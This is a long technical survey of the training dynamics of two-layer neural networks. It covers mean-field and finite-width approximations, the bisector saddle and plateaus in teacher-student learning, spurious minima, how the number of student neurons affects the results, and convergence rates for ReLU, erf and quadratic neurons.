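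The interaction part makes the proof harder. On its own it can only reduce the mean squared displacement, since H is positive semidefinite. But neurons leave the flat region at different times, so an error could grow as one neuron leaves, pass to a neuron that leaves later, and grow again. A long chain of such transfers could still produce exponential growth.

Glasgow and colleagues rule this out with a stability condition. Under it, a neuron's own displacement can grow by at most a polynomial factor in d and the training time T. The average effect of displacing one neuron on the others that are still far from every teacher neuron must also be at most of order 1/T. Neurons spread over a high-dimensional sphere usually interact weakly, because their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular.

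Once neurons gather around a teacher neuron, they interact strongly, so the proof needs a different condition there, called local strong convexity. It requires the field to pull a displaced neuron back at a rate at least proportional to the square root of the loss. This is possible only if the target consists of separate teacher neurons rather than a continuous family. The general theorem also assumes that the problem's symmetries can map any teacher neuron to any other.

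They verify all these conditions for a single teacher neuron with the same even polynomial activation as the student, non-negative Hermite coefficients and information exponent k ≥ 4. The infinite network reaches a root-mean-square error of δ in a time of order

d^((k−2)/2) / δ^(k−1).

A rough calculation explains both factors. For the error to fall to δ, all but a fraction of about δ of the neurons must have aligned with the teacher. The slowest of these start with overlaps of about δ/√d, so alone they would need a time of order d^((k−2)/2)/δ^(k−2). But the field has weakened to about δ by then, which multiplies this time by another factor of 1/δ.

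With at least d^(13k) neurons and d^(11k) training examples, a finite network stays close to the infinite one for this whole time, with high probability for large d. This was the first such guarantee in which both the width and the training time are polynomial in d. The required width is still enormous, about 10^78 neurons for k = 4 and d = 32.

### Much smaller networks in simulation

Glasgow and colleagues simulated networks with 32 or 64 inputs and between 4,096 and 32,768 neurons, using a network of 65,536 neurons to approximate the infinite one. Each smaller network started with a subset of the largest network's neurons and trained on the same batches. As the width K increased, the mean squared difference between the smaller and largest networks' outputs fell at least as fast as 1/K, even from the smallest width. In nearly every case, it also shrank during training. The squared average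 displacement of the neurons also fell like 1/K, although the displacements themselves grew roughly linearly with time.

This comparison somewhat understates the distance from an infinite network, because the largest test network shares half of the reference network's starting neurons. At the start of training, the expected squared difference between the two is therefore half what it would be against an infinite network. The effect is small at 4,096 neurons, so it cannot explain the good agreement there.

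They looked for a target on which the approximation fails and found none. Some of their six targets, such as a continuous circle of teacher neurons and a product of four inputs that are each 1 or −1, violate the theorem's conditions. They did not vary d systematically, so the claim that polynomial width is enough for all of these problems remains a conjecture.

Some of the targets cannot be learned from the correlation loss. One is 0.8h₄ + 0.6h₆ in a single direction v, with student activation h₄ + h₆. Under the correlation loss, every neuron aligns with v or −v, and the network outputs h₄ + h₆, with a mean squared error of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. Rescaling the output lowers this error to 0.02 at best.

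If the neurons interact, they can stop short of v. A neuron with overlap m contributes m⁴ to the first coefficient and m⁶ to the second, so tilting it away from v reduces the second more. In very high dimension, the best arrangement is a cone of neurons about 22° from v or −v, with an error of about 0.005. The neurons stay there because the residual pushes them away from v once the network's output in that direction is too large. Glasgow and colleagues also give the earlier example of two teachers at a small angle.

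### When the infinite network is misleading

Glasgow and colleagues keep the weight vectors at length one in all their results. They warn that without this constraint, the infinite network can learn in a way that no realistic network can. An infinite network contains some neurons that start unusually well aligned with the teacher. If a neuron's growth is proportional to its size, these few neurons can grow exponentially and dominate the output.

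For k ≥ 3, the infinite network can then learn in a time of order d^((k−2)/k), whereas a network of polynomial width is expected to need d^((k−2)/2). With k = 4 and d = 10,000 inputs, these expressions equal 100 and 10,000. The infinite network's faster learning depends on neurons that start with an overlap of at least 0.1, which happens in roughly one random start in 10^23. The same problem can arise if training also changes the output weights and they grow without limit.

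Slow convergence near the end of training is a separate difficulty, which Glasgow and Bruna address without assuming local convexity. They show that the local part D_j is at most a constant times the square root of the loss L. The amplification of errors therefore fades as the fit improves, and its total effect is at most exp(C ∫√L dt). If the infinite network's loss falls faster than 1/t², this integral is finite, and a single bound on the difference in outputs holds for all time.

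Individual neurons may still drift away from their copies, but mostly in directions that hardly change the output. The squared difference in outputs is at most of order 1/K if the loss falls faster than 1/t⁶, and decreases more slowly with K if the loss falls more slowly. The linear example above has a loss proportional to 1/t² at late times. Glasgow and Bruna prove a weaker bound for this borderline case.

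Their result allows a search of order log d, as for k = 2, which the 2025 theorem excludes. A much longer search would bring back the exponential factor. They also assume that the loss decays as required, although they observed this decay in many synthetic examples with sufficiently smooth targets.

Adding random noise to training can also keep the finite and infinite networks close at all times, but Glasgow and Bruna note that this often makes the training time exponential. In October 2026, *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* still described convergence under milder, more realistic assumptions as largely open, and the finite-width error as a major obstacle.

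### Training 2,048 neurons separately

Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan (2026), in *Mean field sequence*, tested the idea of a background directly. They first trained a wide two-layer network on unlimited data, with two inputs and a bounded version of ReLU as the activation. Each neuron's two input weights give a point in the plane, and after training these points formed a cloud shaped like a clover leaf.

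Vaintrob and Greenspan then froze this network and trained 2,048 new neurons from random starts, each separately, on the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. Together, the new neurons formed the same clover leaf, and the network built from them had a loss very similar to the original's. When they used a different background, closer to what a lazy network would learn, the new neurons did not reproduce that background's distribution.

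Neurons trained on the leftover error can rebuild the whole network. This may seem odd, because if the frozen network fitted the target perfectly, there would be no leftover error and the new neurons would stay at their random starting points. More precisely, Glasgow and Bruna's bound limits a neuron's speed to a constant times the square root of the loss, so reducing the loss by a factor of 10,000 lowers the limit on its speed by a factor of 100.

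A small residual can still determine where a neuron ends up if another small force balances it. Take linear neurons of any length with a teacher v, and add weight decay, which shrinks each weight vector at a rate λ. If w̄ is the average weight vector of the background, then

dw/dt = v − w̄ − λw.

When the network has settled, every neuron is at v/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.01, the network's output is about 1% too small. A new neuron that trains only on this missing 1%, with the same weight decay, stops where the pull from the error balances the decay, at 0.0099v/0.01 = 0.99v, exactly where the other neurons are. Against a wrong background with w̄ = 0.5v, it would end at 50v, and without weight decay it would keep growing.

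Noise can turn this single resting point into a cloud. In the noisy version of SGD that Mei and colleagues analyse, the resting distribution is proportional to

exp(−β[Ψ(w; ρ) + λ‖w‖²/2]),

where a larger β means less noise. With the background fixed, this formula involves only the neuron's own weights, so neurons trained separately with the same noise and weight decay settle into the same distribution. The post focuses on Bayesian learning, which has similar ingredients, but leaves the experimental details and code for a later instalment. It therefore does not establish which forces shaped the clover leaf.

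With plain gradient flow, the new neurons would generally have to train against the residual as it changed throughout the original run, not just against the final background. They would then follow the same equation as the copies in Glasgow and colleagues' proof, and give a fresh random sample of the trained neurons.

The two-dimensional input also makes the experiment much easier. In a plane, a third of random starts are within 60° of any given direction. In high dimension, almost none are, and a weak residual slows the search further. For k = 4 and 10,000 inputs, a neuron trained on a residual with 1% of the teacher's strength would need about 125,000 units of time, compared with 1,250 at full strength.

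Recombining the neurons is less of a problem. If the 2048 neurons are independent samples from the right distribution, the output error at a typical input is about 1/√2048, or 2%, of the spread between individual neurons' outputs, whatever the input dimension. Repeating the experiment in high dimensions would mainly test whether separately trained neurons can find the right directions in a reasonable time.

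## What happens when the neurons begin to interact?

A neuron in a very wide network barely affects the background it trains against, but when there are only two neurons, each is the other's background and changes in response to it. Li and colleagues analyse the smallest such case, in which two ReLU students learn two ReLU teachers by population gradient flow. From small starting weights, both students first turn to the direction halfway between the teachers, as a lone student would. They stay close together there for some time and then split, one towards each teacher.

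### Both students turn to the bisector

The teachers v₁ and v₂ are unit vectors at an angle α of at most 90°, and all output weights are 1. The bisector is the direction of v₁ + v₂. The splitting direction is v₁ − v₂, which is perpendicular to the bisector. A student has to move along the splitting direction to get closer to one teacher than to the other.

As with the perpendicular ReLU teachers mentioned earlier, the bisector is easier to find than the splitting direction. The degree-1 part of the labels, ½(v₁ + v₂)·x, dominates at a random start in high dimension, and it has no component in the splitting direction.

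For a student of length r in the plane of the teachers, at a small angle φ from the bisector, the teacher term gives

dφ/dt = −(c/r) φ,  c = (1/π)[(π − α/2) cos(α/2) − sin(α/2)].

For perpendicular teachers, c is 0.305, so a student of length 0.001 returns to the bisector at a rate of 305 per unit of time.

The constant c is positive as long as tan(α/2) < π − α/2, which holds up to an angle α of about 127.5°. Li and colleagues prove that up to this angle, the correlation loss for students of length one has a single global minimum, with every student on the bisector. Adding more students doesn't change this. Above that angle, the bisector is not even a local minimum. They also prove that with more than two teachers, each pair separated by the same angle of at most 90°, every student ends at the teachers' average direction.

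When the angle between the two teachers is at most 90°, the teacher term turns a student neuron towards their bisector from every direction except the exact opposite one. Neurons that train separately on the correlation loss therefore cannot learn the two teachers, however many neurons there are, and only the interaction term can separate the neurons.

### The saddle

Once both students point along the bisector, their lengths r₁ and r₂ follow

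dr₁/dt = r₊/2 − r₁/2 − r₂/2,  r₊ = (2/π)[(π − α/2) cos(α/2) + sin(α/2)],

and the same equation with the indices swapped. The three parts are the teacher term, the self-term and the interaction term. The sum r₁ + r₂ approaches r₊, while the difference r₁ − r₂ stays constant. For α = 90°, the square bracket is (3π/4 + 1)/√2 = 2.373, so r₊ = 1.511. A lone student would grow to that length, but two students that start with equal lengths stop at 0.755 each.

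The loss follows from the ReLU formula for the average product of two neurons. With R = r₁ + r₂, the student's output has a mean square of R²/2, and its average product with the labels is r₊R/2. The labels have a mean square of 1 + 1/π. Half the mean squared error is then

L = ½(1 + 1/π) − r₊R/2 + R²/4.

The loss falls by 87%, from 0.659 at R = 0 to 0.659 − r₊²/4 = 0.0885 at R = r₊, where each student is equally close to both teachers. No single ReLU neuron can reach a lower loss on this target, so up to this point the first student alone could do as well as the pair if its weight vector were longer.

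### How the interaction term separates the students

The resting point is a saddle, because a small difference between the students grows. Suppose both have length r and point in slightly different directions in the teachers' plane, with an angle D between them. The teacher term turns both back towards the bisector, which shrinks D at the rate c/r. The interaction term turns each student away from the other at a rate of D/2, whatever their length. Together they give

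dD/dt = (1 − c/r) D.

For perpendicular teachers, the students turn toward each other while they are shorter than 0.305 and turn apart once they are longer. At the saddle, where r = 0.755, the difference between their directions grows at a rate of 0.596. The average of the two directions still returns to the bisector, because the interaction term does not affect it.

As an example, let two students of length 0.001 start 0.5° on either side of the bisector, with perpendicular teachers.

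| Time | Length of each student | Angle between students | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 | 1° | 0.658 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.13° | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.42° | 0.090 |
| 8.5 | 0.76 | 10° | 0.086 |
| 11.6 | 0.79 | 40° | 0.057 |
| 16 | 0.93 | 80° | 0.005 |

Between times 3 and 8.5, the angle between the students grows more than twentyfold, but the loss falls by less than 5% because, near the saddle, it decreases only with the square of the difference between them.

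In this symmetric example, each student goes to the teacher it was slightly closer to at the start. When gradient flow also trains the output weights, Wang found in two-teacher experiments that which student learns which teacher can also depend on how each student's size is split between its input and output weights.

### How long the students stay together

Let s be the average starting length of the students, a their starting difference along the splitting direction, and μ the rate at which that difference grows at the saddle. Li and colleagues prove that, up to a bounded error, the students leave the bisector at time

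T = (1/μ) ln(1/a) − ln(1/s).

For perpendicular teachers, 1/μ is 1.68, so a starting difference ten times smaller adds 3.9 units of time. In high dimension, a is typically about s/√d, so the time grows only logarithmically with the dimension d.

The theorem assumes that the students start with comparable lengths, that both lean towards the bisector, and that they lie on opposite sides of it along the splitting direction. It also requires that the difference a is not much smaller than s/√d and that s√d is small. Random Gaussian weights with a small enough standard deviation meet these conditions with constant probability, but that probability is not close to 1. If the standard deviation stays fixed, the formula predicts that T grows like ½ ln d. In simulations from ordinary random starts, Li and colleagues measured slopes close to ½ for T against ln d. The time from the split to convergence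 hardly depended on d.

The condition on s√d is there because the students can also separate in directions outside the teachers' plane. These differences grow at half the rate of the split between the teachers, but in high dimension they start about √d times larger. By a rough calculation, the difference outside the plane is of order √(s√d) when the split between the teachers becomes sizeable. With 10,000 inputs and students of length 0.0001, that is about 0.1, so the useful split comes first, but with students of length 0.1 it does not.

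### Where gradient flow can stop

Li and colleagues' theorem that every stationary point with two non-zero students is a global minimum or a saddle comes with a full list of these points. The minima are the two exact solutions, with each student equal to a different teacher. The saddles come in four forms:

- Both students point along the bisector, with lengths that add up to r₊.
- Both point exactly away from it, with lengths that add up to a much smaller number, 0.097 for perpendicular teachers.
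- One points along the bisector and the other away from it.
- The students lean out of the teachers' plane on opposite sides, at equal distances from both teachers.

At each of these saddles, the loss curves downward in at least one direction. For angles up to 90°, this settles a conjecture that Tian made in 2017. Li and colleagues also prove that gradient flow converges to one of the two exact solutions from almost every start, large or small, but they give no convergence rate.

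The saddles outside the plane matter in practice. In *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, Straat and Biehl (2019) solved the overlap equations for two students and two perpendicular teachers. The students started at right angles to each other, with lengths of about 0.45 and 0.55. On the plateau, every student-teacher overlap was about 0.52, and the difference between the students grew at a rate of 0.24. These values would be 0.534 and 0.596 at the bisector saddle, but 0.525 and 0.239 at the saddle outside the plane, so the plateau was almost certainly near the second saddle. There, the students are 58° apart and the loss is 0.074. Two students can therefore point in quite different directions on a plateau before they begin to specialise.

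Straat and Biehl's equations for two students assume a small learning rate. *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks* (Citton, Richert and Biehl, 2025) extends this approach to any learning rate.

The landscape theorem does not cover teachers at an obtuse angle, and that case remains open. Nobody has proved an escape time that holds with high probability from a random start. The analysis also assumes that the two teachers have equal output weights. If the weights differ, the labels contain a degree-1 signal along the splitting direction, and the two-stage order described above need not hold. The theorems concern the population loss with fixed output weights, so they do not give the number of examples needed for the split.

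### Plateaus in larger networks

Physicists had described the same sequence in the 1990s. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* relays an explanation by Biehl and co-workers, who also traced the plateau to an unstable resting point. Saad and Solla calculated this resting point for erf networks. With K students and K perpendicular teachers, every student has the same weights there, an equal mixture of all the teachers. A difference between students then grows by a factor of e every

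(π/2K) √(2K − 1) (2K + 1)^(3/2)

units of time, or about 2πK for large K. This is 15 units for two neurons and 22 for three, compared with 1.7 for two ReLU neurons at the bisector saddle. The growing difference raises a student's overlap with one teacher and lowers its overlaps with the others by the same total amount, which leaves the loss unchanged to first order.

The share of the starting loss that remains on the erf plateau hardly depends on the width. It is 3.5% for two neurons, according to Saad and Solla's formula, and about 4% for three. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021) calculate the limit for a very wide teacher, which works out at 4.5%.

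As at the ReLU saddle, the length of the plateau depends on the logarithm of the starting difference. Saad and Solla drew the starting overlaps from between 0 and 10⁻¹². With three neurons, a difference of that size takes about 600 units of time to become noticeable. A random start with 10,000 inputs has overlaps of about 0.01 and would take about 100 units. Their plateau is therefore long partly because their start was unusually symmetric.

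*Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks* (Barber, Saad and Sollich, 1996) compared two starts for two erf students and one teacher. In the first, the students had different lengths and one already overlapped with the teacher, and training showed no significant plateau. In the second, one student had length 0.32 and all other overlaps were zero, and there was a clear plateau. Random variation between runs was largest when the students began to specialise, because a small fluctuation can then determine which student learns the teacher. For one-pass SGD with learning rate η/d, the infinite-dimensional equations predicted the average error to within 10% once d exceeded about 25η for the first start, but for the second, d had to exceed 50,000η.

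Adding a penalty that pushes the students to have different lengths removed the plateau and sped up early training. However, if the teachers have equal lengths, the penalty has to weaken over time, or it keeps the students from reaching the solution.

The angle between the teachers also has a strong effect. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada (2002) derived the splitting rate for two erf students and two teachers at any angle. The table compares it with the rate for ReLU neurons at the bisector saddle.

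| Angle between teachers | Share of starting loss left at the saddle, ReLU | Splitting rate, ReLU | Splitting rate, erf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90° | 13% | 0.60 | 0.066 |
| 60° | 3.6% | 0.36 | 0.047 |
| 30° | 0.40% | 0.17 | 0.015 |
| 10° | 0.014% | 0.056 | 0.0018 |

When the teachers are similar, the plateau is long but the loss on it is low, because one neuron midway between them approximates both well. As the angle between them shrinks, the ReLU rate falls roughly in proportion to the angle and the erf rate with its square. In Inoue and colleagues' numerical solutions, the erf plateau lengthened even faster, roughly with the inverse cube of the angle.

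The plateau almost disappeared at every angle in experiments that used natural gradient descent with a small learning rate. This method rescales each step according to how much it changes the network's output. Near the saddle, it separates the students at a speed inversely proportional to the angle between them, so nearly identical students move apart very quickly. The plateau therefore results from ordinary gradient descent as well as from the loss.

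Plateaus in practical networks can have causes other than symmetry between neurons. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* lists this symmetry as one of several explanations. Kernel methods, which have no neurons to specialise, can also show plateaus in high dimension.

### Three or more neurons

Two neurons are a special case. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998), in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, note that one-pass training differs qualitatively between two hidden neurons and three or more. One difference is in how much the low-degree parts of the labels reveal. Suppose that a student matches the degree-1 and degree-2 parts of its teacher exactly, with all output weights at 1, perpendicular teachers and an activation that has both degrees. With two neurons, the only weights that do this are the teacher's own, in either order. With three neurons there is a whole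 continuum of other solutions. One of them is

w₁ = (2v₂ + 2v₃ − v₁)/3,

with w₂ and w₃ built in the same way. These three vectors have length one, are perpendicular to each other and add up to v₁ + v₂ + v₃, but none of them is a teacher. Only parts of degree 3 or higher can tell this student from the correct one.

Zhou and colleagues find a large-scale version of this when the width grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The student neurons first learn the degree-1 and degree-2 parts of the labels collectively, while each still has an overlap of only about 1/√d with any teacher neuron. The loss then plateaus until individual student neurons begin to match individual teacher neurons. This matching depends on the lowest degree r ≥ 3 that the activation contains, which is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU.

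The wait is much longer than in a narrow network. On Saad and Solla's plateau, every student already has a sizeable overlap with every teacher, so differences grow exponentially. In the wide network, each neuron starts with an overlap near zero, much like a lone neuron with information exponent r. Zhou and colleagues estimate that learning then takes about d^r examples, up to logarithmic factors. This is one power of d more than for a lone neuron, because each neuron contributes only a small part of the output. In simulations with up to 560 neurons and 560 inputs, a fixed learning rate did better, and the time followed the noise-free prediction of about d^(1+r/2). Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the parts already learned, which reduce the noise in the gradient.

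Saad and Solla report that when the teacher neurons differ in importance, the student neurons leave the symmetric state and specialise one after another, starting with the one that matches the most important teacher neuron. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) studies networks with many ReLU neurons at thermal equilibrium, so its control variable is the number of examples instead of training time. It finds that specialisation sets in continuously, without a jump. Nobody has yet analysed gradient flow on three or more ReLU neurons as completely as on two, and larger networks can also have spurious minima.

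Gaussian inputs make the initial collapse more likely because their distribution is the same in every direction. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks on inputs from 25 separate clusters, where the label depends on a different direction in each cluster. In a ReLU network with 4,096 neurons, about 16% of the active neurons ended up aligned with the centre and relevant direction of a single cluster. After they randomised the weight directions, essentially none were aligned this way. A neuron that is active mainly on one cluster gets most of its gradient from that cluster. With such data, the teacher term can favour one feature over the others from the start, and neurons may specialise without first repelling each other.

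## How does the result depend on the number of student neurons?

Two ReLU students learn two perpendicular ReLU teachers from almost every start. With 17 students and 17 perpendicular teachers, only about 13% of random starts succeed. Adding one student raises the share to nearly 60%, but extra students slow down the last stage of training. With fewer students than teachers, even the best weights fit the labels only approximately.

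### Fewer students than teachers

Suppose K student neurons are trained to fit M teacher neurons, with K smaller than M. Each student could copy one teacher or approximate a group of them. *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) compares these options for erf neurons and Gaussian inputs. The teachers have perpendicular input weight vectors of length one and output weights of 1. Gradient flow also trains the students' output weights, which matters because an erf neuron with output weight 1 never outputs more than 1, while the sum of three teachers can come close to 3.

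A lone student has a single best solution, apart from flipping the signs of both its layers. It points along the average of the M teachers, with length 1/√(2M − 1) and output weight M. Its loss is

ℓ(M) = M/6 − (M²/π) arcsin(1/(2M)).

For M = 3 this gives 0.0203, which is also the loss on Saad and Solla's plateau. Three identical students with output weights of 1 compute the same function as one student with output weight 3.

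A wider student network can combine several of these one-neuron solutions. Divide the teachers into groups and give each group to one student. A student with a group of one copies its teacher, and a student with a larger group averages its teachers. Because erf is an odd function, perpendicular neurons have uncorrelated outputs, so the losses of the groups simply add up. Şimşek and colleagues prove that every such "copy-average" arrangement is a stationary point, even if it leaves some teachers out. For three students and five teachers, the main options are:

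| Arrangement | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Two students copy one teacher each, the third averages three | 0.0203 |
| One student copies one teacher, the others average two each | 0.0232 |
| Each student copies one teacher, two teachers are left out | 0.333 |

With K student neurons, the best copy-average arrangement has K − 1 of them each copy a different teacher neuron, while the last averages the remaining teachers. Adding a second teacher to a group raises the loss by 0.0116, a third adds 0.0087, and later ones add about 0.0075 each, so the loss is lowest when all the surplus teachers are in one group. Şimşek and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement is also the best of all possible ones, but only for student networks much narrower than the teacher network.

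They also ran gradient flow from 20 random starts at each combination of widths. When K was below about 0.46M, every run reached the best copy-average arrangement. When K was above about 0.6M, every run ended with each student approximately copying a different teacher. Between these values, both outcomes occurred. The approximate copies have the lower loss only when K exceeds about 0.75M, so for K between about 0.6M and 0.75M, every run ended with a higher loss than the best copy-average arrangement.

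ReLU students ended in similar arrangements, though not exactly copy-average ones. Averaging raises their loss much more, because the loss of a lone ReLU student grows like M² instead of M. The sum of M ReLU teachers has a mean of about 0.4M, and a single ReLU neuron without a bias can't match it on the half of all inputs where it outputs zero.

### Equal numbers and spurious minima

When the student is as wide as the teacher, a perfect solution exists, but gradient flow can fail to reach it. In 2018, Safran and Shamir showed with computer assistance that ReLU networks of this kind have spurious local minima. According to *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, they also found evidence that wider students have fewer problems.

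In *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Huang (2026) solved the overlap equations numerically from 10,000 random starts at each width and found success rates close to Safran and Shamir's.

| Teachers | Success with equal numbers | Success with one extra student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 86% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 66% | 97% |
| 12 | 45% | 91% |
| 15 | 22% | 75% |
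| 17 | 13% | 58% |
| 19 | 7% | 44% |

When the student and teacher have 17 neurons each, the final losses of the failed runs cluster around distinct levels, starting at 0.0125, 0.0240 and 0.0354. These levels correspond to one, two, three and so on student neurons that point against a teacher neuron.

A ReLU neuron that points the wrong way is less wrong than it looks, because

max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z.

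A student at −v therefore produces the same output as the teacher v, except for a missing linear term v·x. The other students can supply this term by shifting their weights slightly towards v. Adding a small vector u to a ReLU neuron's weights adds about u·x/2 to the linear part of its output, so with 16 other students, each has to add only about an eighth of v. The student at −v can then no longer rotate towards v without disrupting this correction. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* describes this as a compensation mechanism, which fails when too many students point the wrong way. The calculation also suggests why failures are more common in wide networks, where more students share the correction and each distorts its own output less.

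An erf neuron that points the wrong way has the wrong sign on its entire output, so the other neurons would have to offset a much larger error. In a few test runs with 12 erf neurons in both the student and the teacher, none of the local minima contained such a neuron.

The paper calculates the loss levels by assuming that all students facing the right way are interchangeable, as are all those facing the wrong way. With 17 students and 17 teachers, this reduces 442 overlaps to 11 unknowns. The resulting losses closely match those in the simulations.

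The loss at the spurious minima is fairly low. At the lowest level, the mean squared error is 0.025, while the labels have a variance of 5.8, so the student explains 99.6% of the variance but gets the teacher's weights wrong.

Smaller networks can fail too if the teacher's output weights have different signs. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* reports that when two perpendicular ReLU teacher neurons have output weights of −1 and 1, some runs end in minima where both student neurons align with the same teacher neuron. These minima remained at every angle tested between the teacher neurons.

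### How an extra neuron opens a way out

Suppose gradient flow has stopped at a spurious minimum, and add one ReLU neuron with almost no length. The new neuron is too small to affect the others, so it trains alone on the residual f* − f. Let g(u) = E[(f* − f) σ(u·x)] be the correlation between the residual and a unit-length neuron in direction u. The new neuron grows if g is positive in its direction.

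Such a direction always exists. The old students have stopped moving, so g is zero in each of their directions, and the residual is uncorrelated with the student's total output f. For teachers of length one, this gives

2L = E[(f* − f)²] = E[(f* − f) f*] = Σ_m g(v_m).

If the loss is above zero, g must be positive for at least one teacher. A small neuron pointing towards that teacher grows and lowers the loss, so the old minimum is no longer a minimum in the wider network. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* reports a related result that Safran, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2021. They split an existing neuron into two that together compute the same function, and showed that the loss then curves downwards in some direction.

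The pull on the new neuron is weak. At the lowest spurious level with 17 teachers, g averages 0.0015 over the teacher directions, compared with 3.0 when the student's output is zero.

This argument rules out the old minima but not new ones in which the extra neuron has grown to a substantial length. The next table shows the losses from Huang's simulations with 17 teachers, again from 10,000 starts for each width.

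| Students facing the wrong way | Loss, 17 students | Loss, 18 students | Runs, 17 students | Runs, 18 students | Runs, 19 students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0.0125 | none found | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.0240 | 0.0117 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.0354 | 0.0195 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.0453 | 0.0263 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

One extra student neuron eliminates the minima in which a single neuron faces the wrong way. Minima with two or more such neurons remain in a modified form, with roughly half the loss. Runs with four such neurons are slightly more common with 18 student neurons than with 17.

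The figure for 19 students is uncertain, because the same paper's comparison of training methods gives a success rate of 77.5% for ordinary gradient descent with that many students, and 99.5% when training also updates the output weights. With 17 students, 13% of runs succeeded whether or not the output weights were trained.

Another set of simulations used 20 teacher neurons and 20, 21 or 22 student neurons, with 1,000 random starts for each number of students. The losses again settled into discrete bands. With 20 students, most runs stayed in bands above zero. The share of runs that reached zero rose with 21 students and again with 22.

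In the paper's direct test of escape from a spurious minimum, students started at the minimum with small random changes to their weights. Students as wide as the teacher returned to it, whereas wider students moved away.

Huang also looked for low-loss paths between copies of the same minimum that differ only in how the student neurons are numbered. When the student and teacher had equal numbers of neurons, the paths had to cross ridges of higher loss. When the student had one extra neuron, the middle of the path usually fell to zero loss, which suggests that the surviving minima have very narrow basins. Huang treats this as exploratory because the paths are sensitive to numerical details.

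Extra students help only if they can shrink or can share a teacher's length with other students. When the paper fixed every student neuron's length and output weight at 1, a network of 19 students could not fit 17 teachers. The lowest loss it reached was about 0.355, far above any of the spurious levels in the table.

### Why extra neurons slow the final approach

One student neuron is enough to learn a single ReLU teacher, and its loss eventually falls like e^(−t). Xu and Du prove in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* that with two or more students, the loss falls only like t^(−3). Gradient descent from small random weights still reaches the teacher with high probability, but gradient flow cannot make the loss fall faster than t^(−3) except from special starting weights. One exception is when the students start out identical, because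 they then act as a single neuron.

Two students are enough to see the mechanism. Let the teacher v have length one, and let the students be v/2 + z and v/2 − z, where z is perpendicular to v and has a small length s. If both students are active on an input, their outputs add up to v·x, which is correct. If neither is active, the output is zero, which is also correct. Errors occur only in the thin wedge of inputs where one student is active and the other is not. Both the width of this wedge and the error inside it are of order s, so the mean squared error is of order s³. For small s, the closed-form ReLU equations give

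L ≈ 4s³/(3π),  ds/dt ≈ −2s²/π.

At late times, s is therefore about π/(2t), and the loss is about 1.6/t³. If s starts at 0.5, reaching a loss of 10⁻⁹ takes about 1,180 units of time. A lone student that starts at right angles to the teacher with length 0.001 takes about 19 units.

Single-neuron training gives the wrong answer here because of the self-term. For a lone student, this term equals −w/2 and shrinks any sideways part of the weights exponentially. With several students, the self-term combines with part of the interaction term to give −½ Σ_l w_l. If the students lean in opposite directions, their sideways parts cancel in this sum, and only the weak force from the wedge brings them together.

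Freezing one student and training the other also hides the slow part of training, because that part is a joint movement of both students. The trained student quickly moves to roughly v − w₂, where w₂ is the frozen student, and stops there.

How much the slow decay matters depends on the starting weights. Two students that start with length 0.001 have sideways parts of only about 0.002 once they have aligned with the teacher. The loss then falls quickly to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ before the slow stage begins. This is consistent with Xu and Du's theorem, whose lower bound has the form (Γ₁t + Γ₂)^(−3), because a large Γ₂ postpones the slow decay. For a wide ReLU teacher, a much better chance of avoiding spurious minima usually matters more than further reducing an already small loss.

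With smooth activations, the loss falls as a different power of t. The opposite sideways parts leave an output error of order s² on all inputs, so the loss is of order s⁴ and falls like t^(−2). According to Xu and Du, Richert and colleagues observed this rate in simulations of erf networks.

Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2024), in *How do students become teachers*, extend the t^(−3) result to several ReLU teachers. They fix the numbers of students and teachers and use gradient descent with small steps and a suitable start. The students form one group per teacher, and the neurons within each group end up with balanced sizes. The analysis begins after weak recovery, when the students already overlap noticeably with the teachers, so it describes the approach to a solution but does not establish how often a random start leads there.

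### Quadratic networks

With the activation z², it is possible to work out the effect of width almost completely. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2024), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, study networks that average the outputs of quadratic neurons. The student's output depends on its weights only through the matrix

Z = (1/K) Σ_j w_j w_jᵀ,

and the loss is a convex function of Z. They prove that every local minimum is global, whatever the number of students. Gradient flow from a random start therefore always reaches the lowest loss possible at that width, which is zero if K is at least M or at least the input dimension d.

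If there are too few student neurons, Z cannot have as many non-zero eigenvalues as the teacher's matrix. When the teacher's eigenvalues are all different, the student network keeps the K largest and their eigenvectors. It also raises each eigenvalue it keeps by the sum of the lost eigenvalues divided by K + 2. For example, if the teacher has eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1, a student with two neurons ends with 3.25 and 2.25. A quadratic neuron has a positive mean output, so the increase replaces part of the mean that the missing directions would have contributed. Unlike erf students, quadratic students do not average the weaker directions into one neuron.

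Extra student neurons again slow the final approach. With K = M < d, the loss falls like e^(−4λt), where λ is the teacher's smallest non-zero eigenvalue. If K and d are both larger than M, Martin and colleagues prove a bound of order t^(−2), which their simulations closely follow. The student's matrix then has surplus eigenvalues that must shrink to zero, and each shrinks at a rate proportional to its own square. Convergence is fastest when the student is exactly as wide as the teacher, but in practice nobody knows the teacher's width in advance.

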